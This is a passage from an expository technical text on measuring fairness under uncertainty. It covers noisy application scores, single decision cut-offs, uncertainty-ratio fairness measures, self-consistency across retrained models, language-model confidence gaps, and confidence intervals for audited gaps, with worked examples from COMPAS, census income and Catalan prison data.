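An employer or university can reduce noise by asking for more information, but some applicants may be unable to provide it. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) model this trade-off in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. In their model, an application has several parts, such as grades, recommendation letters and test scores. Each part has a *precision*, which is one divided by its error variance, and the total precision is the sum across the parts.

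In the employer's example, the existing test has a precision of 4 in group A and 1 in group B. Adding a second test with an error variance of 1 in both groups would raise these to 5 and 2. If the cut-off on expected quality stays at 1, the share selected rises from 13% to 14% in group A and from 8% to 11% in group B. The increase is larger in group B because the employer knew less about its members before the second test.

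But if the employer requires the second test and only two thirds of group B can take it, the share selected from group B falls to about 7%. Requiring the test increases that share only if more than about 71% of the group can take it.

Garg and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists in general, then ran simulations based on application data from the University of Texas at Austin. In some realistic settings, dropping the test improved both the academic merit and the diversity of the admitted class, and in others it made both worse. A university therefore can't tell from a test's accuracy alone whether requiring it is fair.

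The evidence also conflicts on which group has the noisier scores. Garg and colleagues quote a 2020 University of California report that found test scores more predictive for underrepresented students, the opposite of the SAT evidence that Aigner and Cain cited. A university would need to check this for its own applicants and tests.

The model assumes that the university already corrects for any part of the application that systematically understates one group's ability, which it can do by adding the average shortfall back to each of that group's scores. No similar correction exists for noise, because the university doesn't know which applicants had bad luck. A quota can raise the number of people selected from group B, but it doesn't help the university identify which of that group's applicants are the most able.

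### Is it fair to apply one cut-off to accurate estimates?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then treat people with similar risks alike. If a mistake does equal harm whoever it affects, this also minimises expected harm. In bail decisions, for example, any other rule would sometimes detain a lower-risk defendant while releasing a higher-risk one.

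This standard makes many comparisons between groups misleading. Suppose the employer selects everyone in both groups whose expected quality is above 1. Those selected have an average true quality of 1.45 in group A and 1.32 in group B, because more of group A's estimates are far above the cut-off. An auditor who compared these averages could wrongly conclude that group B had a lower cut-off. This problem is called *infra-marginality*. An average over everyone selected depends on people far from the cut-off, so it doesn't show whether both groups faced the same one.

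Error rates have the same problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If judges detained everyone with an estimated risk above 25%, they would detain a larger share of the Black defendants who would not reoffend. To equalise these false positive rates at the least cost, judges would have to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two numbers the other way round, which contradicts its own argument.)

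The researchers also equalised the false positive rates by making the model worse. The original model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. The researchers blurred the estimates for Black defendants until that figure fell to 57%, barely better than chance, and the false positive rates became equal. Judges using the blurred estimates would detain fewer Black defendants, but which ones they detained would depend mostly on chance rather than on how dangerous the defendants were. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a poor guide to which group's predictions are more uncertain.

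Applying one cut-off to accurate estimates often requires using group membership. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending without considering sex. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be detaining women at a lower risk of reoffending than men. Similarly, an employer who applies one cut-off to raw scores accepts lower expected quality from group B than from group A. At a score of 1, expected quality is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

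The strongest argument against the single cut-off is that a very good applicant has a 93% chance of being selected in group A but a 50% chance in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people with the same estimate. Garg and colleagues also compare people with the same true quality, and they proved that ranking by expected quality cannot give equally able people the same chance in both groups unless total precision is the same. Better estimates would narrow the gap, but until the employer has them, someone must decide whether it matters more to compare people by estimate or by true quality.

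Corbett-Davies and Goel accept some exceptions to the single cut-off, such as when a decision-maker is averse to risk or when a diverse class benefits every student. The 2023 version recommends that institutions weigh such benefits openly instead of imposing a mathematical fairness criterion. The employer would then decide whether equal selection rates are worth a 1% loss in average quality.

The defence of the single cut-off also depends on why the scores are noisy. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, so it scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated within both groups. The bank can then apply one cut-off and reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. They consider this discrimination because the bank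 chose to ignore better information. They also note that an inexperienced developer could produce similar results by accident. In either case, an auditor would find nothing wrong with the scores or the cut-off, and would have to ask what other information the bank could have used.

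## Can a model have equal error rates and still be unfairly uncertain?

An auditor who finds equal selection rates and error rates across groups can still check whether the model's predictions are equally certain for each group. In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) proposed using this comparison as a separate test of fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that several authors now treat a gap in predictive uncertainty as a sign of unfairness.

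### A ratio of average uncertainties

The test divides the average uncertainty in one group by the average in the other. Kuzucu and colleagues count a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. They calculate separate ratios for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, usually by drawing ten versions of a Bayesian neural network. They add up the variances of both possible outcomes, so their aleatoric figures are twice p(1 − p), or 0.5 for a coin flip, but the doubling cancels out in the ratios.

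They argue that a model can pass this test and fail point-based measures, and vice versa. Their proof consists of three artificial datasets, each with 100 points for every combination of group and outcome.

| Dataset | Accuracy (minority, majority) | Aleatoric estimate (minority, majority) | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95%, 95% | 0.493, 0.105 | 4.68 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 95%, 95% | 0.192, 0.219 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
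| 3 | 74%, 93% | 0.335, 0.323 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

On the first two datasets, the model passes every point-based test but fails one of the uncertainty tests. On the third, it passes the uncertainty tests but wrongly labels 38% of the minority's negative cases as positive, compared with only 4% of the majority's.

### How far can aleatoric uncertainty differ if errors are equal?

For epistemic uncertainty, the independence claim is right. The bank whose five models disagreed only about group B still passed every point-based test.

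For aleatoric uncertainty, the answer depends on whether the scores are calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model misclassifies 5% of a group. If everyone in the group has a 5% chance of the less likely outcome, the average uncertainty on the doubled scale is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. If instead the outcome is certain for 90% of the group and each outcome has a 50% chance for the other 10%, the error rate is still 5%, but the average uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. These are the two extremes. A calibrated model with error rate e has an average aleatoric uncertainty between e and 2e(1 − e), so the averages for two groups with equal error rates always differ by less than a factor of two.

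A calibrated model therefore could not produce the ratio of 4.68. An average of 0.493 means that the network gave probabilities of around 56% to answers that were right 95% of the time. Under the paper's formulas, features in that minority group are positive for everyone with one outcome and negative for everyone with the other, so the outcome is fully predictable and the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The ratio was high because the model was far too underconfident about one group, which a check of within-group calibration would also have found.

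The third dataset has the opposite problem. The error rates were 26% for the minority and 7% for the majority, so a calibrated model would be at least about twice as uncertain about the minority. The two uncertainty estimates were equal because the network was much too uncertain about the majority.

So the proof shows that a model's reported aleatoric uncertainty can be equal or unequal between groups regardless of its errors. It shows this for the actual aleatoric uncertainty only within fairly narrow limits.

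### Real defendants and real incomes

Kuzucu and colleagues then trained networks on the COMPAS data, which record whether 6,172 defendants reoffended, and on the census income data. On COMPAS, the aleatoric ratio was 1.46 between Black and white defendants and 3.36 between defendants under 25 and those over 45. The corresponding epistemic ratios were 1.55 and 4.35, and all four ratios fail the test.

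The next table compares their aleatoric estimates with the range that a calibrated model with the same error rate could have.

| Group | Error rate | Aleatoric estimate | Range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black | 30% | 0.23 | 0.30 to 0.42 |
| COMPAS, white | 32% | 0.16 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| COMPAS, under 25 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| COMPAS, over 45 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
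| Income, women | 13% | 0.01 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Income, men | 27% | 0.01 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Every estimate is too low, so the networks were overconfident about everyone. They were most overconfident about white and older defendants, which accounts for much of the gap. With these error rates, a calibrated model could not have had a ratio above about 1.8 by age or 1.3 by race. The uneven overconfidence still matters, because a judge who trusted the network's probabilities would be misled more often about some defendants than others. The remedy is to recalibrate the model, but a reader would not conclude that from a report of high "data noise" among young or Black defendants.

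The income result is stranger because the aleatoric ratio between women and men was 1.00, which counts as perfectly fair, even though the network was wrong about 27% of the men and estimated almost no uncertainty for them.

A well-calibrated model would probably have failed the test. Aleatoric uncertainty is p(1 − p), so it depends on how common the outcome is. High earners are rarer among the women in these data, so a model that used only a person's sex would be about half as uncertain about women. The model would count as unfair under the test, though nothing is wrong with either prediction. This matters less on COMPAS, where the reoffending rates of 52% for Black and 39% for white defendants are both near one half and on their own would give an uncertainty ratio of only 1.05.

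### What the epistemic ratios measure

The ratio of 4.35 comes from two small values, 0.0010 and 0.0002. This means the ten versions of the network typically differed by about 2.2 percentage points for defendants under 25 and by 1 point for those over 45. The ratio of 1.55 by race comes from 0.0006 and 0.0004, or spreads of about 1.7 and 1.4 points. Differences this small change a decision only for people very close to the cut-off. On the income data, the denominators are so near zero that the ratios reach 151 by race and 521 by sex.

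The small numbers may be wrong, because different methods give very different estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues (2024) looked at how often models disagree about a defendant's label and reached a conflicting result on COMPAS.

In the COMPAS dataset, predictions for Black and male defendants have higher epistemic uncertainty than those for white and female defendants, even though the dataset contains more Black and male defendants. Kuzucu and colleagues rightly conclude that counting people is a poor way to find out where data are lacking. They also blame the higher uncertainty on an imbalance between reoffenders and non-reoffenders in those groups, but by their own counts those groups are the more balanced ones. Reoffenders make up 52% of Black defendants and 48% of men, compared with 39% of white defendants and 35% of women.

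A simpler possible explanation is the way most classifiers compute probabilities. They calculate log-odds and convert them into a probability, so the same change in log-odds moves a prediction more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Shifting the log-odds by 0.1 moves a 50% prediction by 2.5 points but a 90% prediction by only 0.9. A group with more predictions near 50% will therefore show more epistemic variance even if the model has learned equally well about everyone. In all three COMPAS comparisons (race, age and sex), the group with the higher aleatoric estimate also has the higher epistemic one, as we would expect if this explanation were right, but nobody has tested it on these networks.

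### A target or a diagnosis?

Equal uncertainty would be a bad goal. The bank in the earlier example, which lacked job-tenure records for most of group B, could bring the ratio to exactly 1 by deleting tenure from group A's files, but this wouldn't benefit anyone in group B.

Kuzucu and colleagues anticipate this. They write that their formula could serve as a training objective, but that forcing the estimates to match would not necessarily change the real uncertainties, which come from the data. They defend the measure as a way to find causes. A high epistemic ratio suggests that one group needs more data, and a high aleatoric ratio suggests noisy features or labels. *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, accordingly uses uncertainty in training rather than trying to equalise it. It estimates uncertainty separately for men and women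 to decide how much weight each item of a depression questionnaire gets.

Kuzucu and colleagues' best example of using uncertainty to diagnose a cause of unfairness is a set of YouTube videos by 961 people, some of them depressed. The dataset's creators had cut every video at about ten minutes, and depressed women, who made the longest videos, lost 71 seconds on average. When the model used only audio, the ratio between women and men was 1.32 for aleatoric uncertainty and 1.38 for epistemic uncertainty. They attribute the gap to the cutting.

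This explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain the model on uncut recordings, and the other results fit it poorly. The pictures were cut at the same point as the sound, yet with pictures alone the ratios were 1.11 and 0.96. With sound and pictures together, both ratios were 1.00, although the model was right about 73% of the men and only 59% of the women. The audio model had counted as unfair on three of the four point-based measures anyway.

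In the measure's favour, changing the size of the COMPAS network changed the estimates but not the order of the groups. The measure may therefore be good enough to show which group to examine more closely, even where the size of the ratio means little.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe types of discrimination rather than types of uncertainty. Aleatoric discrimination comes from biases inherent in the data, which limit how accurate any fair model can be. Epistemic discrimination is the remaining gap between the current model and the best fair one. A model could have a lot of either without being more uncertain about one group than another.

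### Which uncertainty estimates can be trusted?

If the estimates are unreliable, so is any comparison between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, built a benchmark to test the estimates themselves, based on two axioms:

- *Consistency*: training procedures that differ only slightly in one setting should give the same person similar uncertainty.
- *Calibration*: the estimated variance should equal the actual variance of outcomes among people with the same features and group membership.

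Both axioms are necessary, since a model that assigns zero uncertainty to everyone is consistent. Neither axiom requires equal uncertainty across groups, so a model that assigns 0.15 to group A and 0.24 to group B satisfies both if those are the true values.

The benchmark covers ten datasets of 747 to about 69,000 cases. Five of them, including COMPAS, the census income data and German credit records, have yes-or-no outcomes. The other five have numerical outcomes, such as law-school grades and medical costs. To test consistency, Rosenblatt and Witter varied the depth of the decision trees in a standard model, keeping accuracy similar, and recorded how much each person's uncertainty estimate changed. The table gives the change in the estimate for the worst-affected person, as a range over the five yes-or-no datasets, and a calibration penalty for COMPAS. Lower is better in both columns.

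| Estimate | Movement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Test of whether the ensemble's votes differ from an even split | 0.40 to 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Chance that two models in the ensemble disagree | 0.21 to 0.26 | 1.5 |
| √(p(1 − p)) from one model trained to give good probabilities | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.6 |

The simplest method does best overall. The penalty is log loss, which is commonly used to train classifiers. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone would score 0.69, so on this reading the three ensemble methods do worse than that constant prediction.

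However, that reading holds them to the wrong standard. For the loan applicant to whom all five models gave a 60% chance, the models' spread is zero. The benchmark treats this as certainty about the outcome, but the spread was only meant to describe disagreement between the models. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that two of the ensemble estimates can't be read as standard deviations, and for those they recommend a looser test, which sorts people by estimated uncertainty and checks whether outcomes vary more where the estimate is higher. The ensemble's standard deviation and the simple method passed this test, while the other two showed no visible relationship between estimated uncertainty and variation in outcomes.

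The calibration axiom concerns only aleatoric uncertainty. The winning estimate depends only on p, so it gives both loan applicants with a score of 0.6 the same value, 0.49, and doesn't reflect the disagreement about the second. The benchmark is a good guide to measuring aleatoric uncertainty but is little help with epistemic uncertainty. It also suggests that an auditor who has calibrated scores for each group doesn't need a separate aleatoric ratio, because the auditor can calculate it from the scores and will learn more by looking at them directly.

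Rosenblatt and Witter propose a fairness measure for numerical predictions. Ordinary demographic parity compares the share of each group whose predictions exceed a given value, and the gap is the largest difference across all values. Their version first replaces each prediction with a random draw from a bell curve with the estimated mean and spread. For predicted law-school grades, the gap between racial groups falls from 0.97 to 0.20, which they describe as a substantial improvement in fairness without any explicit intervention.

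Most of this improvement comes from the blurring. If a school ranked students by their central predictions, the ranking could be just as unequal as before. The gap in the students' actual grades is 0.48, and with accurate spreads the gap in the blurred predictions would be close to that figure rather than far below it. On all five numerical datasets, the gap in the blurred predictions is smaller than the gap in actual outcomes. In the same benchmark, withholding uncertain predictions reduces errors but does not improve the balance between groups.

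### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can also sort people into categories. Researchers can measure its confidence by the probability it assigns to each answer, a confidence score it generates when prompted, or how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question.

These figures can change a great deal even when the model ranks people equally well. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested how well models could predict from ten facts about a person whether that person earned over $50,000. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked people equally well before and after it was trained to follow instructions. But in a multiple-choice format, its confidence was 7 points too low before that training and 22 points too high afterwards. A ratio of average uncertainties could shift just as easily. Two of the models also scored Black people an average of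 13 and 17 points lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The other models had no such striking gaps, and some reversed the pattern.

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, object that Kuzucu and colleagues compare uncertainty without asking whether the answers are right. A model that is confidently right about one group and confidently wrong about another passes. Their measure, UCerF, gives each answer a value from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), with complete uncertainty at 0. It then compares pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun:

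fairness of a pair = 1 − ½ × |value for one pronoun − value for the other|

In one pair of sentences, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness, and the model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. With "her", Falcon-40B gave 83% to the nurse and 2% to the physician. With "his", it gave 39% to the nurse and 37% to the physician. Both answers are correct, so equalized odds shows no difference, but the values are 0.90 and 0.00 and the pair scores only 0.55.

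Wang and colleagues tested ten open models. On an older set of such sentences, Mistral-7B fell from fifth place under equalized odds to ninth under UCerF, because it was often confident when wrong. On their own set of 31,756 sentences, Pythia-1B was both the fairest model and the least accurate. Wang and colleagues recommend reading UCerF alongside accuracy, which seems necessary because a model that gave every answer equal probability would get a perfect UCerF score.

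The groups compared can also be people other than those a model makes decisions about. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 hate-speech classifiers with the judgments of white and non-white men and women, and found that some classifiers predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models play people of different ages, races and genders. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 stated lower confidence when playing women, though their answers were about as accurate, while GPT-4o's confidence was balanced. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) introduced a calibration measure that compares the gap between confidence and accuracy for male and female pronouns.

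The cleanest evidence comes from medicine. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine models 2,364 questions from American medical licensing exams, then repeated them with one added sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. They asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. Because the case and the correct answer stay the same, differences in base rates can't explain the results, though they can for the income data.

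When the added sentence described the patient as homosexual, accuracy fell in all nine models, significantly in seven. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, lost 7.2 points of accuracy and 5.5 points of confidence. GPT-4.1-mini lost 3.1 points of accuracy and only 0.1 points of confidence. Part of the accuracy loss comes from adding any sentence at all, since describing the patient as heterosexual also lowered accuracy, by 2.7 points for OpenBioLLM-70B and 1.4 for GPT-4.1-mini.

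GPT-4.1-mini is the more worrying model because its confidence barely changed. A clinic that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would send about as many gay patients' cases as before, and would miss more errors in the cases it didn't send. GPT-4.1-mini would still look fair under the test that Kuzucu and colleagues propose.

GPT-5.1, the most accurate of the nine models, lost 1.4 points on the multiple-choice questions but 3.8 when it answered in its own words. In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis. When the case also said that the patient was homosexual, the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV instead and remained highly confident, although nothing in the case supported that answer. Sexual orientation can be statistically relevant to some diagnoses, and Testoni and Calixto did not separate such legitimate inferences from stereotypes across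 the whole set of questions.

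## How much of a measured gap between groups is chance?

An auditor who finds a gap in error rates between two groups has usually measured it once, on one model and one set of test cases. Training the model again could give a different gap, and so could testing it on different people. The auditor can study the first kind of variation by training many models and the second by calculating a margin of error, but neither method corrects mistakes in the records.

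### How often do two models agree about a person?

*Self-consistency* is the probability that two models from the same learning process, trained on different samples, classify a person alike. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimate it by training B models on bootstrap samples and counting the answers. If B₀ models answer "no" and B₁ answer "yes", then:

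self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The fraction is the share of pairs of models that disagree. Suppose the bank trains 101 models, of which 50 would refuse an applicant and 51 would approve. The fraction is 5,100/10,100, so self-consistency is 0.495, and if the bank used just one of these models, the applicant's result would be close to a coin toss. If 10 models refuse and 91 approve, self-consistency is 0.82. If all 101 agree, it is 1, even if they are all wrong, because the formula doesn't include the true outcome.

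Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on the COMPAS reoffending data. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. On the census income data, most people scored above 0.9.

The paper compares groups by measuring the distance between their distributions of self-consistency. This distance is the average amount by which one group's values would have to move to match the other's. On COMPAS, the distance between white and non-white defendants was 0.007, which is almost zero. On the income data, the distance between men and women was 0.127, with less consistent predictions for men. The paper also gives 0.063 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of this difference is less certain than its direction. One plausible reason for the less consistent predictions is that high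 earners are more common among men, which leaves more men near the cut-off, where small changes in a model can change the prediction.

### Does voting remove the gap?

Averaging over many models should reduce the first kind of chance. Cooper and colleagues extended *bagging*, a standard method in which models trained on bootstrap samples vote on each case. Their version works as follows:

1. Train 101 models on bootstrap samples.
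2. Calculate each person's self-consistency from the 101 answers.
3. If it is at least 0.75, give the majority answer. Otherwise, abstain.

With 101 models, a threshold of 0.75 means that at least 87 must agree. On COMPAS, the random forests abstained on about 54% of defendants, and *logistic regression*, a simpler model that adds up weighted features, abstained on about 23%. In a second version, each of the 101 models was replaced by an ensemble of 51 models. The ensembles were more alike than the single models, so the abstention rates fell to about 11% for random forests and 4% for logistic regression.

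The researchers concluded that most standard fairness datasets are "close-to-fair" once arbitrariness is accounted for, even without any method designed to improve fairness. On COMPAS with logistic regression, they reported gaps in false positive rates of only 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. They argued that the larger gaps in earlier work often came from testing just a few models, which happened to be unrepresentative.

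But the error rates in their detailed results do not match their definitions. They define the false positive rate in the usual way, as the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model wrongly labels positive. For non-white defendants, their tables give a false positive rate of 14.7%, a false negative rate of 18.3% and a total error rate of 33.0%. The first two add up to the third, as they do in group after group. This suggests that the researchers divided both kinds of error by the size of the whole group, which understates both rates and hides differences between groups with different outcome rates.

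The tables also give the share of each group that the model labels positive, which is enough to recalculate the usual rates. In each pair below, the first figure is for non-white defendants and the second for white defendants.

| COMPAS models | Published "false positive rate" | Usual false positive rate | Usual false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single models | 14.7%, 12.6% | 29%, 21% | 37%, 53% |
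| Logistic regression, voting with abstention | 11.4%, 8.4% | 22%, 13% | 34%, 55% |
| Random forests, single models | 18.0%, 16.0% | 35%, 26% | 39%, 51% |
| Random forests, voting with abstention | 10.0%, 6.8% | 20%, 10% | 27%, 54% |

COMPAS is far from fair by the usual definition. The false positive gap was 8 to 10 points before and after voting. The false negative gap grew from 16 points to 21 with logistic regression, and from 12 to 27 with random forests. Voting with abstention made the remaining predictions more accurate, but the improvement was uneven.

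On the income data, the correction reverses the gap. In the published figures for single random forests, the models appear to miss high earners more often among men (11.6%) than among women (5.3%). By the usual definition, they miss 37% of high-earning men and 46% of high-earning women, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found. After the correction, the gaps are still about 3 points or less in data on Taiwanese borrowers and in predictions of employment compared by race.

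This problem does not affect the findings on self-consistency, because they don't depend on error rates. Many predictions on COMPAS do depend on which model the researchers happened to train. But the corrected figures don't support the claim that the measured unfairness is mostly due to this randomness.

Auditing a learning process is also different from auditing a single model. The average gap over 101 models describes what usually happens when someone trains a model this way, but a bank that uses only one of them exposes its applicants to that model's gap, even if another training run would have produced a smaller one.

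### Why do two studies of COMPAS disagree?

Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference in self-consistency by race on COMPAS. Kuzucu and colleagues found an epistemic uncertainty ratio of 1.55 between Black and white defendants on the same data, which fails their test. Both results can be right because the teams measured different things.

Kuzucu and colleagues measured how much the probabilities varied, whereas self-consistency depends only on whether the probabilities fall on the same side of the cut-off. Suppose half of the bank's models give an applicant a 49% chance of repaying and half give 51%. The variance is 0.0001, but the models split evenly on whether to approve, so self-consistency is about 0.5. If half give another applicant 70% and half give 90%, the variance is 100 times larger, but every model approves, so self-consistency is 1. A group can therefore have a higher variance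 and still receive more consistent decisions.

They also varied different things. Kuzucu and colleagues drew ten versions of a single Bayesian network trained on one set of data. Cooper and colleagues trained each model on a new sample, and compared white defendants with all others instead of only with Black defendants. The type of model also matters, as the abstention rates of 23% and 54% show. Self-consistency depends on both the person and the learning process, so a defendant can get the same prediction from nearly every logistic regression model while the predictions from random forests are split almost evenly.

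The ratio of 1.55 reflects a difference in typical spread of only about 0.3 percentage points, which fits reasonably well with the finding that self-consistency hardly differs by race.

### Do equally accurate models treat people alike?

*Model multiplicity* is the existence of many models with similar accuracy that disagree about individuals. It can arise even among models trained on the same data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) found that fairness measures for neural networks varied widely between training runs, mainly because of the order in which the networks processed the training examples. Performance on under-represented groups was especially unstable.

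They also found that changing the order for a single *epoch*, one pass through the training data, was enough to control each group's accuracy with a negligible effect on overall accuracy. This could make a model fairer with little computation. It also means a developer could train a model repeatedly and show an auditor only the run with the smallest gap. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a similar risk in the analysis, where different design and evaluation choices can give the same model very different fairness scores.

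Accuracy limits how much models can disagree. Suppose five models are each wrong about 20% of people. If they are all wrong about the same 20%, they agree about everyone, but if each is wrong about a different 20%, one model disagrees with the other four about every person. Then 4 of the 10 pairs of models disagree about each person, and average self-consistency is 0.6. Singh and Castillo (2026) proved in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that spreading errors evenly always gives the lowest possible agreement. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, the minimum self-consistency is about 0.54.

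Their own models agreed far more than that. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data on 17,542 releases, they built simple scoring systems that add up points for each risk factor, and kept 78 that had similar accuracy and similarly small gaps between groups. For people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people near the cut-off. The models made similar predictions even though they assigned quite different points to the same factors.

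This looks much better than COMPAS, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 78 models came from different random starts on the same training data, whereas Cooper and colleagues also changed the training sample. Scoring systems are also less flexible than random forests. Singh and Castillo suggest that their constraints contributed to the difference too. They required every model to have small gaps between groups and never to lower someone's risk because of an adverse factor, which left fewer models to choose from.

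Fairness requirements can also increase disagreement between models. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites a finding by Long and colleagues (2023) that imposing group fairness can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary. If a bank must approve ten more people from group B, and 50 of that group's applicants are close to the cut-off, two equally accurate models can meet the requirement by approving a different ten. Whether a fairness requirement increases or reduces disagreement therefore depends on how much freedom it leaves in choosing individuals.

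When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models gives. They justify this by the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. Compared with their original scoring system, using the lowest score reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43% to 28% and raised accuracy from 65% to 71%. It also raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%, though the current RisCanvi model misses 84%.

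The improvement in accuracy may have little to do with multiplicity. About 55% of people in the training data reoffended, compared with 29% in the test year, because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison after recent releases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest of 78 scores partly corrects for that. Raising the cut-off on one model might have had a similar effect.

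### Who happened to be in the test data?

Even if a bank has settled on one model, it can only estimate that model's error rates from the people it tests. Suppose an audit finds that the model approves 800 of 1,000 good borrowers in group A (80%) and 35 of 50 in group B (70%). The standard error of the 10-point gap is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.066

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 points, so the interval runs from 3 points in group B's favour to 23 points against it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 50 people in group B. Doubling the number from group A would barely change the margin, while testing 200 good borrowers from group B would reduce it to about 7 points, and testing about 430 would reduce it to 5.

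These numbers count only good borrowers, because the true positive rate is calculated from them alone. If 60% of group B would repay, the bank needs more than 700 people from the group to get 430 good borrowers. Even a large dataset can therefore give imprecise estimates of error rates in a small group. Women accounted for 655 of the 17,542 releases in the Catalan data. At the same proportion, the 1,881 people in the test year would include about 70 women. If 25 of them reoffended, a miss rate of 31% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Singh and Castillo report that the largest gap in miss rates under their lowest-risk rule was 5.9 points, but they don't give an interval. They give standard deviations for some other models, but these come from ten random starts and so measure only the first kind of chance.

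A *Bayesian* calculation gives a probability for each possible size of the gap. *Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024) starts by treating every mix of the four results (true and false positives and negatives) as equally plausible in each group, then updates on the test counts. It draws many plausible sets of error rates and calculates the gap for each. A simplified version of this method, applied to the bank's audit, gives about a 96% probability that the model treats group B's good borrowers worse, and about an 81% probability that the gap is larger than 5 points. The full method also simulates new test results for each draw, which widens the range of gaps.

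Many researchers test on small datasets by *cross-validation*. In the ten-fold version, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Barrainkua and colleagues repeated this with 100 different splits of the German credit data, comparing younger and older borrowers. The equal opportunity gap varied more from split to split than accuracy did, and which method looked fairer could depend on the split.

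The ten results are also correlated, because any two of the models share most of their training data. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by reducing the counts. If they assume a correlation of 0.1, a common approximation, they divide the counts by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A thousand test results then carry about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by about 38%. They also estimate the correlation separately for each algorithm and group, since some models are less stable than others.

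*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) uses one bootstrap inside another to include both kinds of chance. The outer bootstrap draws a new sample of people and splits it into training and test sets. The inner one resamples the training set and fits a new model each time. The resulting range of gaps reflects both who was in the data and which model came out of training.

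One study applied bootstrap and Bayesian methods to models that limit how much race, sex and age can contribute to predictions. The limit ranges from 0, which allows no contribution, to 1, which allows any amount. With data on 20,800 law students, the methods could distinguish models with neighbouring limits. With 5,855 COMPAS defendants, they could not distinguish a limit of 0.2 from one of 0.5, because the intervals for the models' coefficients overlapped. Some combinations of race and sex included only two defendants. However, checking whether intervals overlap can miss real differences. Both models were trained on the same people, so comparing them within each bootstrap sample might have revealed a difference.

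A model that meets a fairness target on its training data can also miss it on other data. In Panero and colleagues' simulations, the true unfairness was often more likely than not to exceed the target. When the sensitive attributes were more closely related to the other features, the excess could reach 50% of the target. A developer who must keep unfairness below a limit should therefore aim well under it.

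Their results also show that the choice of interval method matters. For linear regression, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the right value 89% to 94% of the time, and a more elaborate double bootstrap usually did better. For logistic regression, the ordinary bootstrap usually did better. A third method gave intervals about 20 times too long. Two competent auditors using different methods could therefore disagree about whether the same gap is statistically significant.

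The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of groups tested. An auditor who tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if none exists. *Same Model, Different People* describes work by Cherian and Candès, who address this by calculating limits that hold for all groups at once. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which would widen the margin in the bank's audit from 13 points to 20.

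### No gap shown, or no gap exists?

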